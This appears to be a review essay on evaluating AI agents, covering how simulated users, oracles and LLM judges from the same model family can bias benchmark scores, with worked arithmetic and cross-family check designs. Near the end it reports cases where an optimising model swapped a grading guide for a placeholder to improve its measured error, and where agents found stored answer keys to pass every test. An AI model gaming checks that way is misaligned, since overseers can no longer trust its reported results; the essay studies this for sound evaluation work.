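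In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. In the table, mean reward is the agent's success rate averaged over four kinds of business, and fidelity is the share of conversations in which the customer followed every instruction that applied.

| Simulated customer | GPT-5.5's mean reward | Customer's fidelity |
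|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | .779 | .612 |
| Gemma-31B | .737 | .845 |
| Gemma-26B | .720 | .759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .720 | .752 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .644 | .599 |

The 15-point range is a general oracle effect that may include a family effect. GPT-5.5 did worst with one of the two GPT customers, and the other tied for second-last. Any benefit from a related customer was too small to offset whatever else lowered its success rate with these two. But both are small models, and the set has no large GPT customer. GPT-5.5's success rate with GPT-5.4-mini also varied by domain. It was within half a point of the best in banking but almost 30 points below the best in retail. Each task ran only once per customer, and Jain and Sandhu propose testing a second agent next.

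Their results also show that an instruction does little to restrain an oracle. Every customer had a written rule to wait until the agent asked for a piece of information, but breaking that rule was the most common failure, with 480 cases. In one telephone-support conversation, the customer gave its name and number before the agent had said anything.

These disclosures had little effect on success. The agent's success rate was 4.3 points lower on average in conversations with an early disclosure, but the median difference was a 3.3-point increase. In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed too much. A benchmark that counts questions would therefore show a change that the success rate doesn't show. Disclosure should matter more for success in tasks like the library's, where an agent may never think to ask about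 closed days, than in support tasks, where any competent agent will ask for a phone number.

The experiment by Seshadri and colleagues also used a single agent, so it too shows only a general oracle effect. The agent did best when Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. They note that τ-bench may have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data, and that they can't separate the effect of this from that of its greater ability. A customer that has seen the tasks could steer the conversation towards the expected result, which would help any agent.

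Among strong models, the choice of oracle can matter much less than whether the oracle is a model or a person. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users and on 82.4 to 84.4% with three frontier models as users. These appear to be GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the frontier models in the paper's other comparisons. With small Qwen models that had not been trained to act as users, the success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) kept Gemini 3.7 Flash as the assistant in 90 episodes of a simulated kitchen. Success rates were similar whether Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-6 Astra played the user, and much lower when smaller open-weight models did.

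In both experiments, the agent did no visibly better when the oracle was the same model. But each experiment had only one agent, so a family advantage could still be hidden if the related oracle was less helpful in general.

### Several agents with several oracles

*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few tables with several agents and several oracles. The benchmark covers professional tasks, such as hospital triage and customs processing, for which no public software exists, so a language model simulates the software. The model receives a description of the starting state and answers the agent's tool calls, which makes it the oracle for everything the agent needs to find out. Eight agents attempted the same 382 tasks with each of three simulators.

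The average completion rate was 67.9% with Gemini 3 Flash as simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. The choice of simulator had a very large effect on the average, although GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents under all three. Part of this effect may arise because Hu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to check that the benchmark's tasks were solvable.

Transcripts with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent show how a simulator can make a correct strategy fail. In an emergency department task, the agent had to discharge one patient and move another into the vacated room. GPT-5.2, the simulator, invented two more empty rooms. The agent used one of them, and the result failed the scoring rules, which required the vacated room. In a task about returning a faulty product, GPT-5.2 compared a 2023 delivery date with the current date and refused the return as too late, although the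 task had no such rule.

In another case, Hu and colleagues blame GPT-5.2 for leaving a database specialist off a staff list, but it may have answered the agent's query correctly. In the printed transcript, the agent asks only for staff of tier 3 and above, and the specialist is tier 2. With the Gemini simulator, the agent asked for tier 2 and above.

Each simulator's general effect on the agents must be removed before looking for a family effect. The next table therefore shows each agent's completion rate minus the average of all eight agents under the same simulator, in percentage points.

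| Agent | Gemini simulator | Qwen simulator | GPT simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.7 | 10.9 | 13.1 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 2 points higher with their own family's simulator than with the other two, and Qwen 3.5 Plus scored about 2 points lower. Each completion rate has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so there is no sign of a family effect, although a small one could go undetected.

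Because average scores differ so much between simulators, whether the GPT simulator appears to favour GPT-5.2 depends on the scale. In relative terms, GPT-5.2 scored 45% above the average with its own simulator and only 17% above it with the other two, but the same lead in points always gives a larger ratio when the average is very low. In log-odds, a scale better suited to percentages, its lead with the GPT simulator falls between its leads with the other two.

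*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of simulators favouring their own model. It tests how well 15 models handle upset or demanding users. A simulator plays the user and, after each reply, updates one number for the user's negative emotion and another for the relationship with the agent. The score compares the final numbers with targets set for that scenario. Each model was tested twice, once with Qwen3-Max as the simulator and once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

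| Agent | Qwen3-Max simulator | DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 | 23.3 |
| Average of the other 13 models | 13.0 | 14.3 |

The difference of differences is (20.6 − 14.8) + (23.3 − 14.4) = 14.7 points. Relative to the 13 other models, Qwen3-Max gained 7.1 points from its own simulator and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.6. Human judgments suggest that these gains did not reflect better performance. When people talked to pairs of anonymous models and chose the better one, Qwen3-Max ranked 8th and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 9th. Qwen3-Max had ranked 3rd with its own simulator and 11th with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had ranked 2nd with its own and 10th with Qwen3-Max's.

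Zhu and colleagues call this self-bias, which is a more accurate term than "family effect". The other three Qwen models scored an average of 1.0 point lower with the Qwen simulator than with the DeepSeek one, while the ten models unrelated to either simulator scored 1.4 points lower, so the Qwen relatives had an advantage of only 0.4 points. Even the own-model result is somewhat uncertain, because MiniMax-M2.5, which is related to neither simulator, scored 9.2 points higher with the DeepSeek simulator, a bigger change than DeepSeek's own.

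*EIBench* also can't show whether the simulators are favourable as oracles or as judges, because the same model writes the user's replies and scores the conversation. When Qwen3-Max is talking to itself, it might write replies that make the conversation easier, or it might give the same conversation a higher score.

Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-Max as the simulator. Before training, the agent scored 3.4 with Qwen3-Max and 5.8 with the DeepSeek simulator, so it had no advantage with the simulator from its own model family. After training, it scored 28.7 with Qwen3-Max and 18.9 with DeepSeek. Training with Qwen3-Max evidently produced this advantage, although the agent may have learned what that simulator rewards as well as how to interact with it.

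Ordinary quality checks might not detect an oracle that favours one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, instructed a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but evaluation methods adapted from three earlier studies did not penalise the biased simulator. A simulator's good marks for realism or consistency are therefore weak evidence that it treats agents equally. The experiment shows the effects of favouritism, but it does not show that a shared model family causes it.

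### Restricting the oracle's answers

A lookup program closes all four channels. The library's agent requests the value of `loan_period` and receives 21. There is no phrasing to interpret, and the program returns only the requested value, without guessing. It would also have kept the hospital's list of rooms fixed. However, the agent has to know which variables it can request, and a list of them gives away part of the task. An entry called `closed_days_count` reveals that closed days matter, which a real client's one-paragraph request would not do. Lookup therefore suits logic problems with named variables much better than projects where the main difficulty is noticing what is missing.

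A fact sheet with stored answers, as in HiL-Bench, still lets the agent ask natural questions. It removes differences in the wording of answers and prevents invented facts. It also limits extra disclosure if each entry holds only one fact. If "21 days" and "closed days do not count" share an entry, every agent that asks about the loan period gets both. The oracle can still misunderstand a question, so agents that use phrasing familiar to it could keep an advantage. The exchange is also less realistic when the agent misunderstands an answer, because a person would rephrase it and the oracle can only repeat it. Merely instructing a model to stay within the sheet is a much weaker safeguard, as the customers in *UserProxyBench* showed. *Not Every User Says It All* eventually kept the model fixed and directly set how much of the user's information reaches the agent, instead of leaving disclosure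 to the simulator.

With fixed refusals, the oracle answers any question the sheet does not cover with "I have no information about that." This prevents guesses, such as "the usual rule applies", and hints, such as "not as far as I remember". However, the agent may have to finish with less information than a helpful client would have found for it. *MeDxAgent* (2026), a system for medical diagnosis by conversation, lists frequent "I don't know" replies from the simulated patient among the likely reasons for a remaining 9.4-point shortfall in accuracy. It also lists the difficulty of long conversations and possible contamination of the training data, so the effect of the refusals alone is unknown. A separate fixed reply for questions the oracle could not interpret would at least tell the agent whether to rephrase or move on.

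Restricting what an oracle discloses may make it more like a real user. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) began with a simulated patient that simply supplied information, then made it more lifelike in stages. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the doctor, gathered markedly less of the relevant information when the patient's disclosure was controlled. People in the τ-bench study also released information more gradually than models did. Using stored sentences reduces realism more than limiting disclosure does, because it removes the variety of real users' language, such as vague replies, changes of mind and half-answered questions.

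Where that variety is part of the test, researchers can let the oracle answer freely and log its disclosures. For each reply, the log records the agent's question, the facts the oracle revealed, whether the agent had asked for them, and any claim that is not on the sheet. Logging makes some of the channels measurable but removes none of them. If a Claude oracle volunteers two extra facts per task to Claude agents and one to all other agents, while a GPT oracle volunteers one to every agent, the second fact suggests a family effect that the oracle's general talkativeness can't explain.

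The log needs reliable labels for what happened. In the telephone-support tasks, Jain and Sandhu compared a Claude model's grades with a mechanical record of the customer's actions. The customer failed to take a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of those the Claude model passed the customer on every criterion. A program can label actions and fixed-form facts such as "21 days", but a reader still has to label paraphrases and hints.

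## What goes wrong when agent, oracle and judge are related

Suppose the library's agent and oracle both wrongly treat a book as overdue on its due date, and the agent writes a letter telling borrowers that they are already late. A judge from the same model family may make the same mistake and give the letter full marks.

When related models fill all three roles, they may check the work against a belief they share instead of against the facts. This is the circularity argument, and it has four steps:

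1. Related models share some of their errors.
2. A judge tends to accept errors it would make itself.
3. An oracle can introduce such an error into the agent's work, or confirm one the agent was already going to make.
4. The score can therefore rise although the work has not improved.

There is plenty of evidence that models share errors, less that judges accept the errors they share, and very little about the oracle's part.

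### What shared errors do to a score

Suppose an agent is right on 70% of tasks and any judge passes 95% of correct work. The reported score then depends on *f*, the share of wrong work that the judge passes:

$$\text{score} = 0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times f$$

If an agent gets 70% of its tasks right and each judge accepts 95% of the correct work, an unrelated judge that also accepts 10% of the wrong work gives a score of 66.5 + 3 = 69.5%. A related judge that accepts 40% of the wrong work gives 66.5 + 12 = 78.5%. The 9 extra points all come from wrong answers. The unrelated judge's score is close to the true 70% partly by luck, because the correct work it rejects (3.5 points) nearly offsets the wrong work it accepts (3 points).

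If the agent now follows an oracle that gives a wrong answer on 10 tasks in every 100, all of which the agent would otherwise have got right, its true accuracy falls to 60%. If the related judge shares the oracle's misconception, it passes these ten answers at the same rate as correct work and reports 57 + 9.5 + 12 = 78.5%, the same as before. The unrelated judge reports 61%.

The oracle might instead confirm ten errors that the agent would have made anyway. If the related judge reads the oracle's reply and now passes those ten at the 95% rate, its score rises to 84%.

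| Oracle's effect | True accuracy | Unrelated judge | Related judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Misleads the agent on 10% of tasks | 60% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| Confirms existing errors on 10% of tasks | 70% | 69.5% | 84.0% |

A related judge can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose the same judge grades an unrelated agent that is right on 75% of tasks, and passes only 10% of that agent's wrong work. It gives this agent 73.8% and the related agent 78.5%, so the worse agent scores almost 5 points higher.

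Showing a family effect requires evidence that a judge passes a larger share of the wrong work from related agents than from other agents. A high pass rate for wrong work is not enough, because a judge that guesses would also pass much of it.

### Errors that related models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

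Related models agreed more. On Hugging Face, having the same developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and having the same base architecture with another 7.6 points. On HELM, having the same developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement.

Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong options tempt nearly every model. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, set a higher one. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 questions in biology and psychology. For each pair of models *i* and *j*, they used the other 16 models to estimate how hard each question was, and then calculated

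$$\text{BEI}(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_t\,(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t})$$

*T* is the number of questions, and *Y* is 1 if the model got question *t* wrong and 0 if it got it right. *p* is the model's expected probability of error on a question of that difficulty, and *a* is the share of the other models that answered correctly. The index averages zero if two models' errors are independent after accounting for difficulty. Weighting by *a* makes joint failures on easy questions, which difficulty explains least well, count the most. A second measure counts how often two models choose the same wrong option, adjusting for how popular that option is with the other models.

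Kuai and colleagues found strong links within model families, such as the Llama models. They also found links between models from different developers, so the first step of the argument isn't limited to related models.

### Whether judges accept the errors they share

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect grading by using the answers of each developer's most accurate model as the answer key for all the other models. Each model used as a key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. But an answer key accepts every error it contains, so the second step of the argument is true here by construction. The experiment shows how much shared errors could distort grading, but it doesn't test whether a model asked to grade an answer would accept the errors it makes itself.

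Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used real judges. They measured the similarity of two models with

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the two would give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. Take two models that are right 70% of the time on questions with ten options. By chance they agree on about 50% of questions, 49% where both are right and 1% where both make the same mistake. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. The measure works with the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

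Nine judges then graded 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 of the same questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models tend both to resemble a good judge and to deserve high scores, so Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, which left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

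These correlations don't separate scores for wrong answers from scores for correct ones. If two agents are equally accurate, a judge may score one higher because it shares more correct answers with that agent and so rejects fewer of them by mistake. Similarity would then raise the score even if the judge and the agent shared no errors.

Kuai and colleagues come closer by measuring precision, the share of the answers a judge passes that are correct. In the worked example, precision is 96% for the unrelated judge and 85% for the related one. Three judges graded answers to law and business questions that were not used to estimate the shared errors. The more errors a judge shared with a model, the further its precision for that model fell below its overall precision, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the correlation was about 0.45.

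Precision also falls when an agent is merely worse. The unrelated judge's precision would drop from 96% to 90% for an agent that is right on half the tasks, with no change in how the judge grades. Part of the correlation may therefore come from weak models that both fail often and share many failures. A causal test would have to change a model's similarity to a judge while holding its ability fixed, and neither study could do that. Together the studies make the second step likely, but they don't show how much of a pass rate like the example's 40% would be due to kinship.

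### The oracle's part

An oracle can introduce an error, as the GPT-5.2 simulator did when it invented empty hospital rooms. But the agent it misled was unrelated to the simulator, and the scoring rules caught the mistake.

Evidence on confirmation is indirect. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) added misleading remarks to multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-72B answered 66.5% correctly when the prompt claimed that leading experts recommended a particular option, and 95.5% when it contained an irrelevant remark about an option instead. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 50.5% and 93.5%. An oracle has similar authority because it speaks as the client who knows the facts, so its reply could sway both the agent and a judge that reads the conversation.

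None of this requires the models to be from the same family. In the experiments with invented concepts, models shared many guesses, but mostly regardless of family. The third step is therefore plausible for any oracle, but it remains a conjecture that a related oracle makes it worse. A direct test would vary the families of oracle and judge separately and compare the scores with known answers. *EIBench* varied both only together, by using the same model as oracle and judge.

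### A judge that reverses the human order

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) report a case where scores did not match the quality of the work. They studied rankers, which sort search results by relevance, and had Gemini models judge how relevant each result was. For comparison, they built a ranking directly from human relevance labels. They call this ranking an oracle, although it does not answer questions.

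On the 2019 test queries, the ranking from human labels scored 0.892 out of 1 when evaluated with human labels, and a Gemini ranker scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the Gemini ranker scored 0.947 and the ranking from human labels scored only 0.864. All the other rankers that used language models also moved ahead of the ranking from human labels under this judge.

The reversal does not prove circularity, because much of it would happen with any judge that disagrees with the human labels. A ranking that follows those labels perfectly can only score lower when the labels change. A comparison with BM25, an older keyword method, is more informative. The Gemini ranker's lead over BM25 was 0.241 with human labels and 0.235 with the Gemini judge. On the 2020 queries, it was 0.216 and 0.214. The judge gave both methods higher scores than the human labels did and did not widen the gap, although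 scores this close to 1 leave little room for widening.

The comparison between the Gemini ranker and one that used FLAN-UL2 shows a smaller sign of favouritism. The two did not differ significantly in either year under the human labels, but the Gemini ranker was significantly ahead in both years under Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements. Google also made FLAN-UL2, so even this is not a clean comparison between families. Style doesn't seem to explain the favouritism, because the judge's scores stayed roughly the same when another Gemini model rewrote the search results.

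Balog and colleagues call it "circularity" when a developer trains a ranker on labels from a model and then has a model judge the ranker. The ranker learns what the judge accepts, and each round of training can strengthen the errors the ranker and judge share.

### Related judges are sometimes stricter

One objection is that judges do not reliably favour models from their own family. The Qwen judge of story feedback was harsher on Qwen models than the other judges were. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family preference for three models that answered the same questions. It subtracts the human scores and the average view of judges from other families, which leaves preferences of +0.028, −0.035 and −0.008 standard deviations, none distinguishable from zero. Kim and colleagues' judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a mistaken answer key marks the right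 answer wrong.

A strict judge can lower the agent's score and still pass errors it shares with the agent. Suppose the related judge in the example passes only 80% of correct work but still passes 40% of wrong work. It reports 56 + 12 = 68%, which is below the unrelated judge's 69.5% and close to the true 70%. But 12 of its 68 points come from wrong work, compared with 3 of the unrelated judge's 69.5. If the agent's true score rises from 70% to 80%, the related judge reports a gain of 4 points, while the unrelated judge reports a gain of 8.5.

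An average preference of zero is therefore reassuring for a leaderboard, but we can infer little from it about individual verdicts. The objection does refute the stronger claim that a related judge must inflate the score.

### A strong relative may beat a weak outsider

A capable judge from the agent's family may also make fewer mistakes than a weak judge from another family, even when the weak judge's overall score is close to the truth. Suppose a weak outsider passes 80% of correct work and 45% of wrong work. It gives the agent a score of 69.5%, the same as the good outsider does, but its verdicts are right on only 72.5% of tasks, compared with 84.5% for the related judge and 93.5% for the good outsider.

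The experiment in *Chain-of-Models* supports this objection. Qwen2.5-72B answered questions containing a misleading remark, and then a model from another family read its reasoning and gave the final answer. In one other chain, Qwen2.5-72B audited Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for each type of remark.

| Model giving the final answer | "Most people chose B" | "Experts recommend B" | Irrelevant remark | "I think it's B" |
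|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no audit | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, auditing Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |

When the remark appealed to the majority, four of the five outsiders did worse than no audit. Kimi-K2.5 had the oddest result, ending at 40% even though it answered 87.5% of these questions correctly on its own and would have reached 83% by copying Qwen's answers. It must have overturned many correct answers, unless something went wrong in the procedure.

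Wang and colleagues conclude that auditing within a family is not enough. Their data don't really test this, because the Qwen chain starts from a different model than the others and no Qwen model ever audited Qwen2.5-72B. Each figure also comes from only 200 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little.

The experiment shows that a judge's distance from the agent can't replace a test of its accuracy. Wang and colleagues devised a rule that picks an auditor for each type of remark based on the auditor's distance from the first model, its accuracy when answering alone, and its measured success as an auditor on a separate set of questions. The rule reached 88.4% on new questions, compared with 80.5% without an audit. Without that last measure, the rule picked Kimi-K2.5 every time and reached 66%.

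### Outsiders share errors too

The most serious objection to using a judge from another developer is that it is not independent either. Kim and colleagues used HELM data to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They estimate that this rate is about 13.5 percentage points higher when each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points higher when the models share a developer.

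Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models: more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when each model was compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of this, since good models that agree on the right answer would all be marked wrong. Kuai and colleagues found significant links among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the kind of models a careful evaluator would combine.

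Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took the 84 graded items on which Jev was most confidently wrong, according to human labels, and checked how small GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek judges had graded them. Of the 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the judges' errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50% would have done so, given how often each judge gives that answer in general. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

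Some of these errors are debatable. On items that several people had labelled, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on items where the human raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges never saw. Still, combining the judges helped little. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the other judges, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Pooling the judges' votes did no better.

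Correcting for shared errors doesn't help much either. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that share errors with the model under test or with each other. This gave an accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 84.7% for majority voting and 88.1% for weighting the judges by accuracy alone.

The worked example therefore made a favorable assumption about the outside judge, that it passes only 10% of wrong work. If it passes 30%, it reports 75.5%, only 3 points below the related judge. An evaluator comparing the two judges would see close agreement, although both overstate the agent's accuracy of 70%. A large gap between a related judge and an outside one is a warning sign, but a small gap can mean either that the related judge is fair or that both judges miss the same errors.

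### Where a fixed test breaks the circle

A test with known answers does not depend on any judge's assumptions. The library's script will fail a program that counts books as overdue a day early, no matter how many models approved it. A script like this would also have revealed the 10-point drop in the agent's accuracy that the misleading oracle caused in the worked example. The script can't grade the letter, and it works only if its expected results come from the library. If a related model writes the test cases from the agent's one-paragraph request, they may contain the shared assumption.

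Known answers can also help when the judge is a model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and tested which ones twelve automated reviewers found. The judges were given a record of each planted error and only had to decide whether the review mentioned it. A judge's blind spots matter much less in this setup, because it doesn't have to find the errors on its own. The three judges, a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model, all agreed in 93.5% of cases.

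The planted errors can still introduce a family effect. A Claude model planted the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in the machine-learning papers, but Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the reviewers. A reviewer might find errors planted by a model from its own family unusually easy or hard to spot, and no choice of judge would correct for that.

Fixed metrics can fail for reasons other than kinship between models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote a judge model's grading instructions to bring the judge's scores closer to reference scores. Once, it replaced the grading guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual scores,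 the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. In another case, a faulty reference label led the system to delete correct compliance rules. Agents that found stored answer keys passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%.

All the agents and judges in that system came from one family, but a judge from another family would not have prevented any of these three failures. Human engineers produced the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match their scores produced the other 39. For those 39, comparing a judge with the reference measures the judge's agreement with another model.

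A person or model also has to decide what a program should check. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, when a reviewer raised a numerical objection to a paper with no planted errors, GPT-4.1 chose what to calculate and Python ran the calculation. For mathematical objections, the researchers used the mathematics module of Skepthical, their own system and one of the twelve reviewers under test. If that module misreads an equation, it can raise a false objection during the review and then confirm it during the check.

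## Designing a check with models from other families

When no test with known answers is available, researchers can replace the model in one role with a model from another family and see whether the result changes. In a judge swap, the new judge grades the same stored outputs. In an oracle swap, the agent repeats the tasks with a new oracle.

Suppose the library benchmark reports that a Claude agent beats a GPT agent by 6 points, with Claude models as oracle and judge. A check of this result has seven steps:

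1. Name the claim at risk, here that the Claude agent is about 6 points better.
2. List which model plays each role, including any model that wrote the tasks or the grading rules.
3. Choose which role to swap and which agents to include.
4. Keep everything else the same, such as tasks, prompts, grading rules and scoring code.
5. Decide in advance how large a shift the claim can tolerate.
6. Run the check, with repeats where chance plays a part.
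7. Report the shift with its uncertainty, and narrow the claim if it fails.

### The claim and the roles behind it

Only results that depend on a judge need regrading by a judge from another family. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents keep track of office projects from chats, meeting transcripts and documents. A script scores 16 of the 18 question types against known answers. The judge's family can affect scores only on the other two types, so Ding and colleagues regraded answers to only those two.

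Replacing the judge with a model from another family can overturn a claim about scores without changing the ranking. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks with images, such as scheduling an event from a photo of its poster. They report that even the best agent, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeds on less than half of the tasks. It scored 48.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, but 53.5% with a Gemini judge and 58.5% with a Qwen judge on the same runs. Opus came first under all three judges, but its score was above half under the Gemini and Qwen judges. Ma and colleagues do describe their scores as a lower bound, because the Claude judge passed 34 of 100 sample runs, while a majority of three human experts passed 44.

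The published comparison of judges doesn't fully support even the claim about order, because it leaves out the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was only 0.7 points behind Opus.

Some models affect a benchmark before any agent is tested on it. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, given the answers, tried each one to check whether it was solvable. Human reviewers then reviewed the results, repaired about 50 of the 300 tasks and removed 42. Opus therefore helped select the tasks on which it later ranked first, and changing the judge can't show whether this selection favored it.

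Ma and colleagues tested the choice of task writer. GPT-5.4 wrote new versions of the tasks from the same outlines, and four agents attempted 100 tasks from each writer. The GPT agent scored 8 points lower on the GPT-written tasks, and the other three scored 6.3 points lower on average, so GPT-5.4 did not benefit from tasks it had written. But a check also needs to include the agents that the suspected effect would help. One worry behind this check was that tasks written by Gemini might favour Gemini agents, and none of the four agents was a Gemini model.

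One model can also hold several roles. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. GPT-5.4 plans each conversation, plays the user, writes the grading rule for each scored turn and judges the replies. Harfi and colleagues swapped only the judge, which was correct because they could not otherwise have attributed a change to it. But the outside judges still applied a GPT model's rules to conversations in which a GPT model had played the user, so the swap could not rule out bias from GPT-5.4's other roles.

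### One agent and one swap

In the simplest design, a judge from another family regrades only the agent most likely to have benefited, usually the one related to the original judge. The change in that agent's score reflects both how severe the new judge is in general and any difference in how the two judges treat this agent.

Regrading only one family's answers can make a stricter judge look like family bias, as the project summaries in *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* show. When Ding and colleagues regraded the summaries with a Claude judge instead of the original GPT judge, a GPT agent's score fell by 9.3 points, from 36.5 to 27.2 out of 100, and a Claude agent's fell by 15.3, from 54.7 to 39.4. If they had regraded only the GPT agent, it would have looked as if the GPT judge had inflated the score of a model from its own family. Three more sets of answers by the GPT model, written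 with better access to the evidence, lost between 9.2 and 14.1 points.

Across all five sets of answers, the Claude judge's scores were 12.2 points lower on average than the GPT judge's. Ignoring direction, the two judges differed by an average of 12.3 points per question. These figures are so close that the Claude judge must hardly ever have given the higher score. The Claude agent led the GPT agent by 18.2 points under the GPT judge and by 12.2 under the Claude judge, so the difference of differences is −6 points. Ding and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of the GPT judge favouring GPT answers.

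Differences in judge severity can produce even larger shifts. On the 100 runs that human experts labelled for Ma and colleagues, a GPT-5.4 judge passed 28% and the Qwen judge 51%. Replacing the first judge with the second would raise scores by 23 points even if there were no family effect. A single oracle swap has the same weakness, because its result includes the general oracle effect as well as any family effect.

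A single swap works better when the claim is about a difference between two outputs from the same agent. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what changes when a prompt tells a model to answer as, say, a cardiologist. A Qwen model was the main judge, the simulated user and one of the eight agents. For the check, four judges scored the same 200 pairs of answers from this Qwen agent, with one answer in each pair written under a persona and the other without. A judge's strictness or bias toward Qwen's writing will affect both answers in a pair about equally, so most of that bias cancels.

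The table shows how much the persona changed each score on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality scored | Qwen judge | Gemini judge | GPT judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, usable procedure | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| No unsupported specifics | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Correct domain claims | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
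| Consistency across turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

The last two effects change sign between judges, so Ji and colleagues report them as specific to the Qwen judge and limit their general claims to the first two effects and the direction of the third. Their largest finding did not need a second judge because a program checked whether answers obeyed explicit instructions such as a word limit. Every model did worse on this check with a persona, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

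The Gemini judge is unrelated to the agent, yet it agrees with the Qwen judge on the direction of all five effects, so the sign changes don't suggest a family effect. The GPT and Claude judges probably reward different qualities in the answers. Two results depend on the choice of judge, which is reason enough to withdraw them as general claims, but a check with only one agent can't show why they do.

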